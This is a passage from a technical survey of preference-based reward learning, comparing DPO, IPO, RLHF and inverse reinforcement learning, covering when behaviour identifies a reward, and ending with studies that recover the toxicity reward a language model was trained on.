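DPO compares complete answers to one prompt, whereas Christiano and colleagues showed people short clips of robots and games. Total reward may be a poor model of how people judge such clips. For example, one clip might show a car driving towards its destination and another might show the car driving away from it, with neither clip lasting until the car arrives. If the only reward is for arriving, both clips have a total reward of zero. The Bradley-Terry model then predicts that people will choose each clip half the time, although most people would presumably prefer the first.

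*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proposes that people judge clips by regret, which is how far the decisions fall short of optimal ones. This model described human raters' preferences better than total reward did and led to better policies. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) points out that low regret is the same as a high discounted sum of optimal advantages. In the example, the car heading the right way has an advantage close to zero, while the other car's advantage is negative.

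*Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) combines regret with the soft policy. Under maximum causal entropy, the advantage Q − V equals log π, so the method replaces one with the other:

P(A ≻ B) = σ( Σ γᵗ log π(aₜ|sₜ) over clip A − Σ γᵗ log π(aₜ|sₜ) over clip B )

A program can fit a policy to this equation by supervised learning, with no reward model, reinforcement learning or model of the dynamics. The equation has no reference policy, so its implicit reward is the log probability of the agent's actions. For complete answers to the same prompt, the two ways of modelling preferences agree, because the sum of the advantages differs from the total reward only by the value of the prompt. They can disagree about clips that start or end in different states.

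The regret model assumes that people know which decisions are best. This is plausible for a car that should drive towards its destination, but less plausible for a robot whose best strategy would surprise people.

### When the recorded preferences are unanimous

DPO has trouble with preferences that look certain. Suppose people always prefer answer A to answer B. The Bradley-Terry model can give A a 100% probability of being preferred only if A's reward is infinitely higher than B's. The policy that best fits these preferences never produces B, however large β is. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the KL penalty then no longer keeps the policy close to the reference.

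Such certainty often arises by chance in small samples. If 80% of people would prefer A, there is a 51% chance that three people in a row choose it. With one comparison, the recorded preference is always unanimous. The DPO gradient shrinks as A's lead grows but never reaches zero, so continued training keeps pushing the policy away from B.

In theory, RLHF has the same problem. Azar and colleagues prove that RLHF and DPO have the same optimal policy whenever a best-fitting Bradley-Terry reward exists, even if the Bradley-Terry model describes people's preferences badly. They argue that in practice developers regularise the reward model and it never assigns infinite rewards, so its imperfect fit keeps the policy closer to the reference policy. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

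Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the logistic loss with a squared one:

loss = (h − 1/(2β))², where h = log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))

The loss now sets a fixed target for the preferred answer's lead and penalises larger leads as well as smaller ones. The target lead is 0.5 with β = 1 and 5 with β = 0.1. If the reference policy chooses A and B equally often and people always prefer A, the IPO policy chooses A 62% of the time with β = 1 and 99% of the time with β = 0.1. The DPO policy chooses A 100% of the time in both cases.

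IPO also changes what the implicit reward represents. An answer's reward is the probability that people prefer it to a random answer from the data, so it always lies between 0 and 1. In a large sample with only two answers, A and B, if 80% of people prefer A, then A's reward is 0.65 and B's is 0.35.

Azar and colleagues tested DPO and IPO on toy problems with three or four possible answers. In one test, they compared each pair of three answers once, with consistent results. DPO gave the winner all the probability at every value of β, whereas IPO stayed near the reference policy when β was large. In another test, answer 1 beat answer 2 in 99% of comparisons but lost to answers 3 and 4 in 75%, while answer 4 beat each of the others in 75%. With β = 0.1, DPO reportedly chose answer 1 and IPO chose answer 4. The DPO result is surprising because, when every pair is equally common, the best Bradley-Terry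 fit ranks answers by their total wins, which puts answer 4 first.

These problems have no prompts, and a handful of numbers represents the whole policy. They show that DPO's optimum need not depend on the reference, but not how close a large language model gets to that optimum in the few passes through the data that developers normally make. Azar and colleagues note that stopping training early also limits the damage, and leave tests on language models to later work.

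## Whether RLHF and DPO are inverse reinforcement learning

RLHF and DPO share much of their mathematics with maximum entropy IRL, but researchers disagree about whether they are forms of IRL. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2024) describes RLHF as building on IRL, with human feedback replacing demonstrations. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues that RLHF is "not an inverse problem in the IRL sense" because it does not try to rationalise anyone's behaviour. On this view, RLHF learns a reward from people's judgements and then solves the resulting MDP, and both steps are forward problems.

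Whether RLHF and DPO count as IRL depends on whether IRL is defined as inferring a reward from any kind of evidence or only from the behaviour of an agent pursuing that reward.

### Choices from different sets of options

The main argument for counting RLHF as IRL is that both fit a reward by maximum likelihood, using a model in which people are exponentially more likely to choose options with higher rewards. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extend this model to many other kinds of feedback. They assume that a person picks an option c from a set C. A reward scores trajectories, but the options may be something else, such as pushes on a robot's arm, so a grounding function ψ translates each option into a trajectory. The person then chooses c with probability

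P(c) = exp(κ r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(κ r(ψ(c′))), summed over all options c′ in C

The coefficient κ measures how reliably the person picks the best option. When κ is zero the choice is random, and as κ grows the person almost always picks the best. Kinds of feedback differ only in their options and in what the options stand for:

| Feedback | Options | Trajectory each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories shown | The trajectory itself |
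| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have performed | The trajectory itself |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given the robot | The robot's planned path, bent smoothly through the new position |
| Switching off | Switch the robot off, or do nothing | Staying put for the rest of the task, or carrying on as planned |

The options a person chooses from affect what a learner can infer. Jeon and colleagues describe a robot that has to cross a room with a rug in it. If a person compares two paths that both reach the goal and rejects the one across the rug, the learner can infer that crossing the rug is bad, but nothing about the goal. If the person demonstrates a path around the rug, the learner can also infer that the goal is worth reaching, because the person could have stopped short of it.

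Demonstrations don't come with a list of the trajectories the person considered, so the designer has to guess them, and a wrong guess can distort the inferred reward. In experiments where a program selected which feedback to request, demonstrations were the best choice early on, when little information about the reward was available, and comparisons were the best choice later.

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) connects RLHF and maximum entropy IRL through the Plackett-Luce model of rankings. In this model, a person picks the best of K options with softmax probabilities, then the best of those that remain, and so on. With two options, it is the Bradley-Terry model. Maximum entropy IRL uses only the first pick, from the set of all possible trajectories.

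Zhu and colleagues suggest splitting each demonstration into comparisons between the chosen trajectory and each alternative. For the driver who takes the motorway on 70 days out of 100, the back road on 20 and the scenic road on 10, the chosen route beats the other two each day. The motorway therefore beats the back road 70 times and loses to it 20 times, a win rate of 78%. It beats the scenic road 70 times and loses 10 times, and the back road beats the scenic road 20 times and loses 10 times. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these results gives rewards of 0, −1.25 and −1.95, the same as maximum entropy IRL.

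This works only when there are few enough trajectories to list. With d features and n comparisons, Zhu and colleagues' bound on the error of the fitted reward is proportional to √(d/n). Their bound for maximum entropy IRL has an extra factor equal to the number of possible trajectories, although they expect splitting the demonstrations would reduce that factor.

### The special-case argument

Zeng and colleagues make the stronger claim that RLHF is a special case of IRL. They argue that IRL models how a person chooses one answer from all possible answers, while RLHF models a choice between two. If only two answers exist, the two models should be the same.

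Their derivation starts from the optimal policy for the RLHF objective, in which the probability of an answer y is proportional to π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β). They then assume the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the ratio between the probabilities of two options does not depend on what else is available. If the scenic road closed, for example, the driver would divide all trips between the motorway and the back road in the old ratio of 7 to 2. Under this assumption, the probability of choosing y_w over y_l is π(y_w|x) / (π(y_w|x) + π(y_l|x)). Substituting the optimal policy gives

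P(y_w ≻ y_l) = σ( (r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))/β + log(π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) )

The Bradley-Terry model has neither the β nor the last term. The last term disappears if the reference policy gives both answers the same probability, so Zeng and colleagues assume a uniform reference policy. Their final formula also drops β without comment, which is harmless if β is 1 or if we measure rewards in units of β.

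The assumption about the reference matters much more, as the driver's routes show. The IRL choice model uses the driver's policy directly, so it predicts that the driver will choose the motorway over the back road 0.7/0.9 = 78% of the time, whatever the reference. The alternative is to calculate the reward that the policy implies relative to a reference and put it into the Bradley-Terry model. With β = 1, the results are:

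| Reference policy (motorway, back road, scenic road) | IRL choice model | Bradley-Terry on the implied reward |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 78% | 78% |
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 78% | 64% |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 78% | 30% |

The two models give the same result only in the first row, and in the last row they rank the roads in opposite order. The IRL model predicts what the driver will do, including anything done by default, while the Bradley-Terry model predicts what the driver would say about the two roads with the default set aside. Someone who takes the motorway out of habit might well say that the back road is nicer.

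The claim can fail even when there are only two possible answers. In the example of the email to a professor, the reward model scored the polite email two points above the rude one, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts that people will prefer it 88% of the time. The optimal policy with β = 1 writes the polite email only 65% of the time, because the reference model gave the rude one a higher probability. The reference model in RLHF is normally a fine-tuned language model, which is very far from uniform, so the condition does not hold in practice.

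The argument that RLHF is IRL works better if we treat the person comparing the answers, rather than the language model, as the agent whose reward we infer. This person has two possible actions, picking one answer or the other, and no reason to favour either by default. Applying maximum entropy IRL to that choice gives the Bradley-Terry model, which does not involve the reference policy.

### Judging an answer and acting on a goal

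A driver who takes the motorway cares about the choice because they have to travel on it, but a rater who picks the polite email does not send it to anyone. Applying IRL literally to the rater's clicks would mean trying to recover the rater's own goals, which may be to follow the guidelines, finish the batch and get paid. RLHF instead treats each click as a report about the quality of the answers. Zhu and colleagues similarly observe that IRL relies only on watching what people do, without asking them for comparisons.

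This is the best objection to calling RLHF a form of IRL, but it does not cleanly separate comparisons from demonstrations. The researchers who guided a robot's arm to put a plate in a rack did so to produce data, not because they wanted the plate put away. The people who write model answers for supervised fine-tuning are doing paid work too. Conversely, a driver who picks one of two routes in a navigation app and drives it is both making a comparison and taking an action with consequences.

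A clearer difference is that IRL from demonstrations has an expert to match. RLHF has no counterpart to Abbeel and Ng's guarantee that the learner will do about as well as the expert, because the trajectories people compare usually come from the learner itself and may all be bad. But a method can aim to outperform its demonstrations and still count as IRL, as T-REX and D-REX do.

Reward-rational choice covers too much to be strong evidence for the broad view. Jeon and colleagues apply it even to an engineer who writes a reward function by hand. They treat this as a choice among possible reward functions, each of which stands for the behaviour it would produce in the training environment. If fitting the formula were enough to make a method IRL, learning from a handwritten reward would also be IRL. Jeon and colleagues call the whole field "reward learning" and use "inverse reinforcement learning"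 for learning from demonstrations.

*A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* points out that maximum likelihood methods for both IRL and RLHF can lose their guarantees when people do not choose as the assumed model predicts.

### Where the planning problem went

IRL from demonstrations usually requires solving a planning problem for each candidate reward, but fitting a reward model to comparisons does not. This may be because writing an answer is a simpler decision problem. Zhu and colleagues treat InstructGPT's training as a contextual bandit, which is an MDP with only one step, where the prompt is the state and the whole answer is the action. Even if each token is treated as a separate action, the dynamics are known.

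Language models do not necessarily turn IRL into a different and much easier problem. Planning can be hard even when the dynamics are known. Sun and van der Schaar list board games as having known dynamics too, and programs that play Go well rely on search and self-play. IRL also does not require more than one step, since the driver with three routes makes a single decision.

The Bradley-Terry model removes the planning problem because its denominator has only two terms. This was equally true for Christiano and colleagues' simulated robots, whose tasks had many steps and dynamics that the learner did not know. Planning returns in the second stage of RLHF, which is ordinary reinforcement learning, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* is right to call that stage a forward problem. The first stage, however, infers a reward that would explain people's choices, so it seems reasonable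 to call it an inverse problem.

Planning is also needed again when developers fit a reward to written demonstrations, because the learner then has to account for every answer the expert could have given. In Zeng and colleagues' IRL method for language models, the current model writes its own answer to each prompt. The program trains the reward to score the demonstration above that answer, using the same kind of loss as for human comparisons. It then improves the model on the new reward, generates fresh answers and repeats. This looks a lot like RLHF with the expert's answer always marked as preferred. The main remaining difference is that standard RLHF fits the reward once and then optimises the policy, whereas this method alternates between the two, although Christiano and colleagues also kept refitting the reward throughout training.

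### Where DPO belongs

Researchers who classify methods by their output tend to separate RLHF from DPO. *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) distinguishes imitation learning, which produces policies, from IRL, which produces rewards, and places RLHF close to IRL because RLHF learns a reward. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) describes DPO as fine-tuning a model without learning a reward function. Zeng and colleagues also classify DPO as needing no reward, but Sun and van der Schaar list it among methods with a learned reward.

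The classifications conflict because DPO trains only a policy, but anyone who has the reference model and β can calculate a reward from that policy. GAIL also produces a policy, but it leaves no useful reward once training succeeds. DPO is therefore closer to IRL than GAIL is, at least in this respect.

However, a model trained by supervised fine-tuning also has an implicit reward. Anyone who counts DPO as IRL because of its implicit reward should therefore count behavioural cloning too, and Sun and van der Schaar do list cloning among the methods for IRL. The term "IRL" would then include the simple copying that IRL was meant to improve on.

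The name seems more useful when reserved for methods that produce a reward someone can inspect or optimise separately. RLHF then qualifies if we count a rater's judgements as behaviour, and DPO does not. Training a policy directly on comparisons is older than DPO. Jeon and colleagues noted in 2020 that much of the work on preference-based reinforcement learning might do this instead of recovering a reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) traces modern RLHF to that field and acknowledges that researchers do not all agree on the boundaries between these terms.

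It is easier to establish each method's properties than to decide whether to call it inverse reinforcement learning. In this table, "interaction" means running the current policy during training, which for a language model means generating new answers.

| Method | Data | Choice model | Interaction | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning (SFT) | Demonstrations | None | None | Policy |
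| Maximum entropy IRL | Demonstrations | Softmax over all trajectories | None, but requires a model of the dynamics | Reward |
| GAIL | Demonstrations | None; matches occupancy measures | Extensive | Policy |
| AIRL | Demonstrations | Softmax over actions, by soft Q-value | Extensive | Reward and policy |
| IQ-Learn | Demonstrations | Softmax over actions, by soft Q-value | Optional | Soft Q-function, which implies a policy and a reward |
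| RLHF | Comparisons | Bradley-Terry | None to fit the reward to existing comparisons; extensive to train the policy | Reward model and policy |
| DPO | Comparisons | Bradley-Terry on the implicit reward | None | Policy, with a reward relative to the reference |

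## How far behaviour determines the reward

An inferred reward can fit the data well without being the expert's own. To study how much behaviour can reveal about the reward, theorists remove other sources of error by assuming that the expert acts exactly as the model says and that the observer has unlimited data. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) make these assumptions in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. If the expert keeps visiting every state and trying every action, the observer can learn both the policy and the dynamics to any accuracy by counting actions and transitions. The remaining question is which rewards would have produced that policy.

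### One reward for every value function

Combining the maximum causal entropy model's equations for the policy and the soft Q-function gives

r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

If the expert's entropy bonus has a weight λ, the logarithm is multiplied by λ. The observer knows everything on the right side of the formula except V, and Cao and colleagues prove that V can be any function. Whatever number we choose for V in each state, π will be the optimal soft policy for the reward r that the formula gives.

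The proof compares the chosen V with the true value function of the reward we constructed. In the state where the true value exceeds V by the most, the excess is at most γ times itself, so it cannot be positive. The same argument shows that the largest shortfall cannot be positive either, so the two functions are equal.

Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers. This leaves n unknowns, one for each state. Setting V to zero gives the reward log π, which contains no information beyond the policy, and every other choice of V adds potential shaping to this reward.

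For example, suppose someone is either in town or at the coast each day, and each evening either stays or drives to the other place. A day at the coast is worth 1 more than a day in town, each drive costs 1, and γ = 0.9. Under the soft Bellman equations, this person drives to the coast on 60% of evenings in town and drives back on 8% of evenings at the coast. The reward log π gives the same percentages, but under it driving to the coast is worth 0.42 more than staying in town, driving back is worth 2.42 less than staying at the coast, and both places have the same future value. Because both rewards produce the same behaviour, watching this person for longer cannot show whether they like the coast or the drive there.

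Cao and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a random MDP with 10 states and 5 actions. They gave the program the expert's exact policy and the dynamics. From six random starting points, it found rewards that reproduced the policy almost perfectly but did not match the true reward.

### A second environment or discount factor

Suppose we also observe a second person with the same tastes who is leaving the next day and ignores the future, so γ = 0. This person drives on 27% of evenings from either place, which shows that driving is 1 worse than staying. The first person's preference for driving to the coast is 0.42, which is 1.42 higher than the second person's −1. The difference can only come from the future, so 0.9 × (V(coast) − V(town)) = 1.42 and the coast's value is 1.58 higher than the town's. Putting this into the formula, we recover the true reward, in which a day at the coast is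 worth 1 more than a day in town. We can rule out the rival story because under it the second person would drive to the coast 60% of the time.

Cao and colleagues prove that two experts with the same reward are enough to determine it up to a constant if their discount factors or dynamics differ in a suitable way. The constant remains unknown because adding the same number to every reward doesn't change behaviour. In their random MDP, they recovered the reward up to a constant, apart from small numerical errors, by adding a second policy with γ = 0.25 to the original one with γ = 0.95.

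The condition is easiest to understand through potential shaping. Each environment has its own set of shaped rewards that fit the expert's behaviour there, and the true reward belongs to both sets. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the reward remains ambiguous if a non-trivial potential in the first environment and another in the second produce the same shaped reward.

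In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turned this into a test that a program can run. The formula for r must give the same answer for both experts for every state and action. With n states and k actions, this gives nk linear equations in 2n unknown values. The reward is determined up to a constant exactly when 2n − 1 of these equations are independent. For 10 states and 5 actions, 19 of the 50 equations must be independent.

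When the two experts differ only in their discount factors, the condition simplifies: any function of the state whose expected next value is the same whatever the agent does must be constant. If the agent's actions influence every aspect of the state, observing experts with two different discount factors is enough.

If the reward is known to depend only on the state, one expert is enough if and only if the same condition holds. This is therefore the exact condition that AIRL's state-only theorem needed. In deterministic environments, it is equivalent to AIRL's requirement that all states be linked. Cao and colleagues show that linkage is also sufficient in random environments if there are at least as many actions with independent effects as there are possible next states.

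Rolland and colleagues also prove that if the environment includes a variable that evolves regardless of what the agent does, such as the weather, no number of experts can reveal the reward, even up to a constant. A person may love sunshine, but a bonus for sunny days rewards every policy equally, so it affects no decision in any of the environments. These variables are common in economics, where prices and demand often move independently of any one firm.

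Restricting the form of the reward reduces the number of unknowns. Rolland and colleagues give a version of their test for rewards that are weighted sums of known features. But a restriction does not always remove the ambiguity. Cao and colleagues assume a quadratic reward in a classic control problem with one state variable and one action variable, and observing one expert still leaves two free parameters besides the constant. Observing a second expert with a different discount factor determines those two parameters.

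These results also assume exact knowledge of the policies and dynamics. If the two environments are nearly the same, the equations are nearly redundant, and small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the reward. The rank test is also sensitive to such errors, so Rolland and colleagues provide a separate condition for estimated dynamics. In practice, it may be harder to be sure that two people have the same reward.

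### What a deadline reveals

One expert can sometimes play both roles. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) studies tasks that end after a known number of steps, with a reward that stays the same throughout. An expert with one step left has no future to consider, so they act like the impatient person in the example. If a stay begins in town and lasts two evenings, the person's choices on those evenings determine the reward up to a constant.

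Kim and colleagues call a model weakly identifiable if behaviour determines the differences in total reward between trajectories with the same start, and strongly identifiable if it determines the reward of every state and action up to one constant. They prove that weak identifiability always holds for a maximum entropy expert in a deterministic environment with a fixed starting state. The probability of a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so the ratio of two trajectories' probabilities gives the difference between their total rewards.

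To get from trajectories to single steps, they write down how often each trajectory visits each state-action pair. Each trajectory's total reward is then a known combination of the unknown single-step rewards, which linear algebra can be used to solve for. This method fails if the trajectories are too much alike. Suppose the person has to move between town and the coast every evening and can choose only the route. Adding c to every reward in town and subtracting c/γ from every reward at the coast then changes the total of all trajectories of the same length by the same amount, so behaviour stays the same. Kim and colleagues give efficient algorithms for checking whether an environment has this problem. Cao and colleagues extend the analysis to random environments, provided that the actions have sufficiently varied effects.

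### What each kind of data leaves open

Other kinds of data leave the reward ambiguous in other ways. Skalse and colleagues treat a data source as a function from rewards to observations, and group together rewards that produce the same observations. They also treat a later use of the reward as a function, such as one that turns a reward into an optimal policy. The data are good enough for that use if all the rewards within each group give the same result.

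Skalse and colleagues allow the reward to depend on the next state, which adds an ambiguity that Cao and colleagues' formula does not contain. An agent treats the earlier gamble, which pays 5 with a probability of 10% and otherwise nothing, exactly like an action that always pays 0.5. Its policy therefore cannot show how the reward is divided among the outcomes. Skalse and colleagues use the term S′-redistribution for moving reward between an action's possible outcomes while keeping its average the same.

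The table summarises their results for unlimited data. "Softmax policy" covers both the action model of Bayesian IRL and the maximum causal entropy policy. In the third column, the reward is used in the environment where it was learned, in states that the agent can reach.

| Data | Changes to the reward that the data cannot detect | Uses that tolerate them |
|---|---|---|
| All optimal actions in every state | Any change that leaves the same actions optimal | Finding an optimal policy |
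| A softmax policy | Potential shaping; S′-redistribution | Finding an optimal or softmax policy |
| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments of any length | Changes to transitions that cannot occur | Any |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Potential shaping with the same potential in every starting state; changes to unreachable transitions | Finding an optimal or softmax policy |
| Exact returns of complete trajectories | Potential shaping with zero potential in every starting state; changes to unreachable transitions | Finding an optimal or softmax policy |
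| Preferences between gambles over complete trajectories | As for noisy comparisons of complete trajectories, plus positive rescaling | Finding an optimal policy |
| Error-free comparisons of complete trajectories | At least the same as for gambles; the full extent is unknown | Finding an optimal policy, but only if the environment is not random |

Comparisons of fragments determine the reward most fully, but the theorem assumes a very flexible set of comparisons, including ones between single steps and even empty fragments. If all the fragments are equally long, adding a constant to the reward at every step cannot change any comparison, so the comparisons cannot determine that constant, which matters in tasks that can end early.

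Noisy comparisons can reveal more about the reward than error-free ones. If three outcomes have rewards of 0, 1 and 5, a person who never makes mistakes always prefers 5 to 1 and 1 to 0, and would give the same answers if the best outcome were worth 20. Their answers therefore don't tell us whether a 10% chance of the best outcome is worth more than a sure reward of 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, someone with the same rewards would choose 1 over 0 in 73% of comparisons and 5 over 1 in 98%, and we can use these frequencies to work out how far apart the rewards are. This inference depends entirely on the assumed form of the errors, so the inferred distances are wrong if people make mistakes in some other way.

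Combining two kinds of data helps when each rules out rewards that the other allows. Skalse and colleagues find that most data sources leave similar ambiguities in a single environment, so they recommend collecting data in several environments instead. The example of the town and the coast also supports this recommendation.

### When ambiguity is harmless

These negative results matter less if we want a reward only to compute an optimal policy in the environment where we learned it. As the third column shows, almost every kind of data is then sufficient, because potential shaping, rescaling and S′-redistribution all leave the optimal policy unchanged. Someone who wants a robot to repeat a task in the same factory can use any of the compatible rewards, provided that the robot optimises it fully.

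Two rewards with the same optimal policy can still lead to different behaviour, because reinforcement learning often stops short of the optimum. Suppose a driver always takes the motorway. One compatible reward gives the motorway 1, the back road 0.99 and the scenic road 0, while another swaps the last two numbers. The motorway is optimal under both, but a learner that ends up with the second-best route would take the back road under the first and the scenic road under the second. Skalse and colleagues suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the ranking of all policies rather than just the best one.

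The reply also fails when the dynamics change. Suppose the chance of winning the gamble rises from 10% to 50%. If the agent values the prize at 5, the gamble is now worth 2.5 and beats the sure reward of 1, but a learner that has inferred a reward of 0.5 whatever the outcome still declines. Skalse and colleagues prove a much stronger result. Wherever the dynamics differ, we can choose any average reward for the affected actions and find a reward function that produces it while fitting the original data perfectly. The data alone therefore don't constrain the average reward of those actions under the new dynamics. This result requires rewards that depend on the next state, but transfer can still fail when rewards depend only on the state and action, as it did for the advantage in AIRL's blocked maze.

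The new environment may also contain states that the expert could never reach. A learned reward function, such as a neural network, will still give these states a value. The demonstrations do not determine that value, so it depends mostly on how the learner generalises.

Economists usually have to predict behaviour in a new environment. Cao and colleagues cite Robert Lucas's 1976 critique of economic forecasting, in which he argued that people change their decision rules when policy changes, so a model fitted to their old behaviour cannot predict the effect of a new policy. Rolland and colleagues give the example of a tax on financial transactions, whose impact depends on investors' preferences for trading. Even so, a forecaster may not need the exact reward. Rolland and colleagues derive a condition under which any reward compatible with two observed experts produces an optimal policy in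 a third environment. For instance, an unknown bonus for sunshine does not affect which policy is optimal if nobody in the new environment can influence the weather either.

### Estimating the whole set of compatible rewards

Most IRL algorithms deal with ambiguity by using a rule to choose one reward, such as the one with the widest margin. Another approach is to estimate the feasible reward set, which contains every reward that fits the expert's behaviour. The inequalities of Ng and Russell already described this set implicitly. Alberto Maria Metelli and colleagues defined it explicitly in 2021 and gave the first upper bound on the number of samples needed to estimate it in tasks with no fixed end.

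Metelli and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, later turned to tasks that last a fixed number of steps. They measure the error of an estimated set by its Hausdorff distance from the true one. This is the largest distance from any reward in either set to the nearest reward in the other, so a good estimate can neither miss compatible rewards nor include badly incompatible ones. They prove that the number of samples an algorithm needs is at least of the order of

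(H³SA/ε²) × (log(1/δ) + S)

where H is the horizon, S the number of states, A the number of actions, ε the permitted error and δ the permitted probability of exceeding it. Halving the error requires about four times as many samples, and doubling the horizon requires eight times as many. When S is large, the requirement grows with its square. According to *Reward Compatibility* (2025), an algorithm from the same work, US-IRL, matches this bound, so no algorithm can improve on it by more than constant or similarly minor factors in the worst case.

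These results assume that the learner can sample the outcome of any action in any state. With a fixed set of recordings, some actions may never appear, and it is then impossible to tell from the data whether certain rewards are compatible. In *Offline Inverse RL*, Lazzati and colleagues (2024) therefore estimate two sets, one inside the feasible set and one that contains it. *Reward Compatibility* describes these as the tightest such sets that an algorithm can learn from recordings. For a closely related target, other researchers obtained an upper bound of order H⁴S²C\*/ε², where C\* is larger when the recordings cover the relevant states and actions poorly.

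All these bounds grow with the number of states, which seriously limits their use in problems like driving or robotics. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) addresses this problem. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) applies the feasible-set approach to suboptimal demonstrators.

The approach usefully keeps the evidence separate from the designer's preferences. But for an optimal expert, the feasible set always includes a reward of zero everywhere, and anyone who needs a prediction for a new environment still has to choose a reward from the set.

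### Inferring the reward a language model was trained on

An auditor might want to know what a language model learned to pursue during RLHF. Ambiguity in the reward matters here, because the reward is what the auditor is trying to find. In theory, this reward is easier to recover than most. If training reached the optimum, anyone with the trained model, the reference model and β can calculate the reward of any answer up to a constant for each prompt, as in DPO. The two studies described here instead inferred rewards from samples of text.

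In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train versions of Pythia with 70 million and 410 million parameters on a known reward for avoiding toxic language, then tried to recover that reward. They fitted a linear layer on top of the original model's internal representation of a text, to score non-toxic text higher than toxic text. The non-toxic text stood for the model's behaviour after training, and the toxic text for its behaviour before. The basic form of the loss weights mistakes twice as heavily as correct rankings.

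The recovered rewards classified 500 labelled sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84.15% accuracy for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger. Joselowitz and colleagues report that both were slightly more accurate than the reward used in training. An exact copy of that reward would have made the same mistakes, so the higher accuracy means that the recovered rewards did not match it exactly. The examples were already divided into toxic and non-toxic, so the linear layer could score well just by learning to detect toxicity. But accuracy fell to 50% for a badly trained version of the smaller model, which suggests that the result depended partly on the model under study.

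The researchers also used the recovered rewards to train new models. On a standard set of prompts, the smaller model's probability of toxic output fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% after the original RLHF. The larger model's fell from 23.7% to 22.3%, compared with 22.2% after the original RLHF. The original training had barely changed the larger model's behaviour by this measure, yet its recovered reward was a more accurate classifier than the smaller model's. This is another reason not to treat classification accuracy as evidence about the model's own goals.

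Ambiguity also appeared within a single run of the algorithm, which produced 60 reward models, one after each pass of training. Eight classified text about equally well but gave very different scores, some penalising toxic text heavily and others mainly rewarding non-toxic text. Joselowitz and colleagues consider this a strength because the different rewards might reflect different human preferences, but all eight came from one model trained on one reward. Part of the difference may also be meaningless, because adding the same constant to every score can turn a penalty for toxicity into a reward for its absence without changing the optimal policy.

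Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, tried to reduce the ambiguity by focusing on difficult examples. They trained four models with 135 million to 410 million parameters to avoid toxic language. For each model, they collected 20,000 pairs of answers, one from before training and one from after. Their failure-aware IRL selects pairs that the current reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally, and a second part of the reward model trains on these pairs with stricter requirements. The algorithm can find failures from its own scores or using true toxicity labels.

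The researchers measured classification and also how closely the recovered scores matched the true reward. For the latter they used STARC, a distance that ignores differences of scale and shift, so lower is better. These are the results for Pythia-410M:

| Method | F1 | AUC | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin IRL | 0.747 | 0.894 | 0.686 |
| Maximum entropy IRL | 0.760 | 0.885 | 0.709 |
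| Failure-aware, maximum margin, true labels | 0.749 | 0.904 | 0.669 |
| Failure-aware, maximum entropy, true labels | 0.757 | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Failure-aware, maximum margin, own scores | 0.770 | 0.898 | 0.850 |
| Failure-aware, maximum entropy, own scores | 0.802 | 0.922 | 0.822 |

F1 and AUC measure classification, and higher is better. The version in the last row classified best, but its scores were further from the true reward than those of either standard method. According to the paper's text, the version without labels had the lowest STARC distance, which contradicts the paper's table. Using true labels brought the scores closer to the true reward, but an auditor who had those labels would already know much of what the audit was meant to discover.

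Patel and colleagues also prove that their stricter requirements shrink the set of compatible rewards. Any added requirement that excludes something does this, and it may exclude the true reward. If two answers are equally toxic, the true reward scores them equally, so requiring a clear gap between their scores rules it out. We would expect the larger distances in the last two rows if this happened often.

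The recovered rewards were still useful for training. In a test with SmolLM2-360M, retraining with a failure-aware reward reduced the rate of toxic output to about 6%, compared with 9% for standard IRL and 4% for the true reward. Many different rewards could pass this test, because it uses them for the same task the algorithm learned them from. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their data cover only detoxification, so the recovered reward may miss other preferences the model acquired.

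## What happens when the model of the human is wrong

Every method that infers a reward assumes a model of how people choose, and the usual models are much simpler than people are. More data can narrow down the reward only if the learner's model is right.

### Mistakes as random noise

The most common assumption is Boltzmann rationality, under which a person in state s takes action a with probability proportional to

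exp(κ Q\*(s, a))

where Q\* is the optimal Q-function for the person's reward. This is the action model of Bayesian IRL. The maximum causal entropy model uses the soft Q-function instead, and the Bradley-Terry model applies the same formula to two options. Many papers call κ the temperature, although in physics, where the formula originated, it is the inverse of the temperature. As before, κ measures how reliably the person picks the best action.

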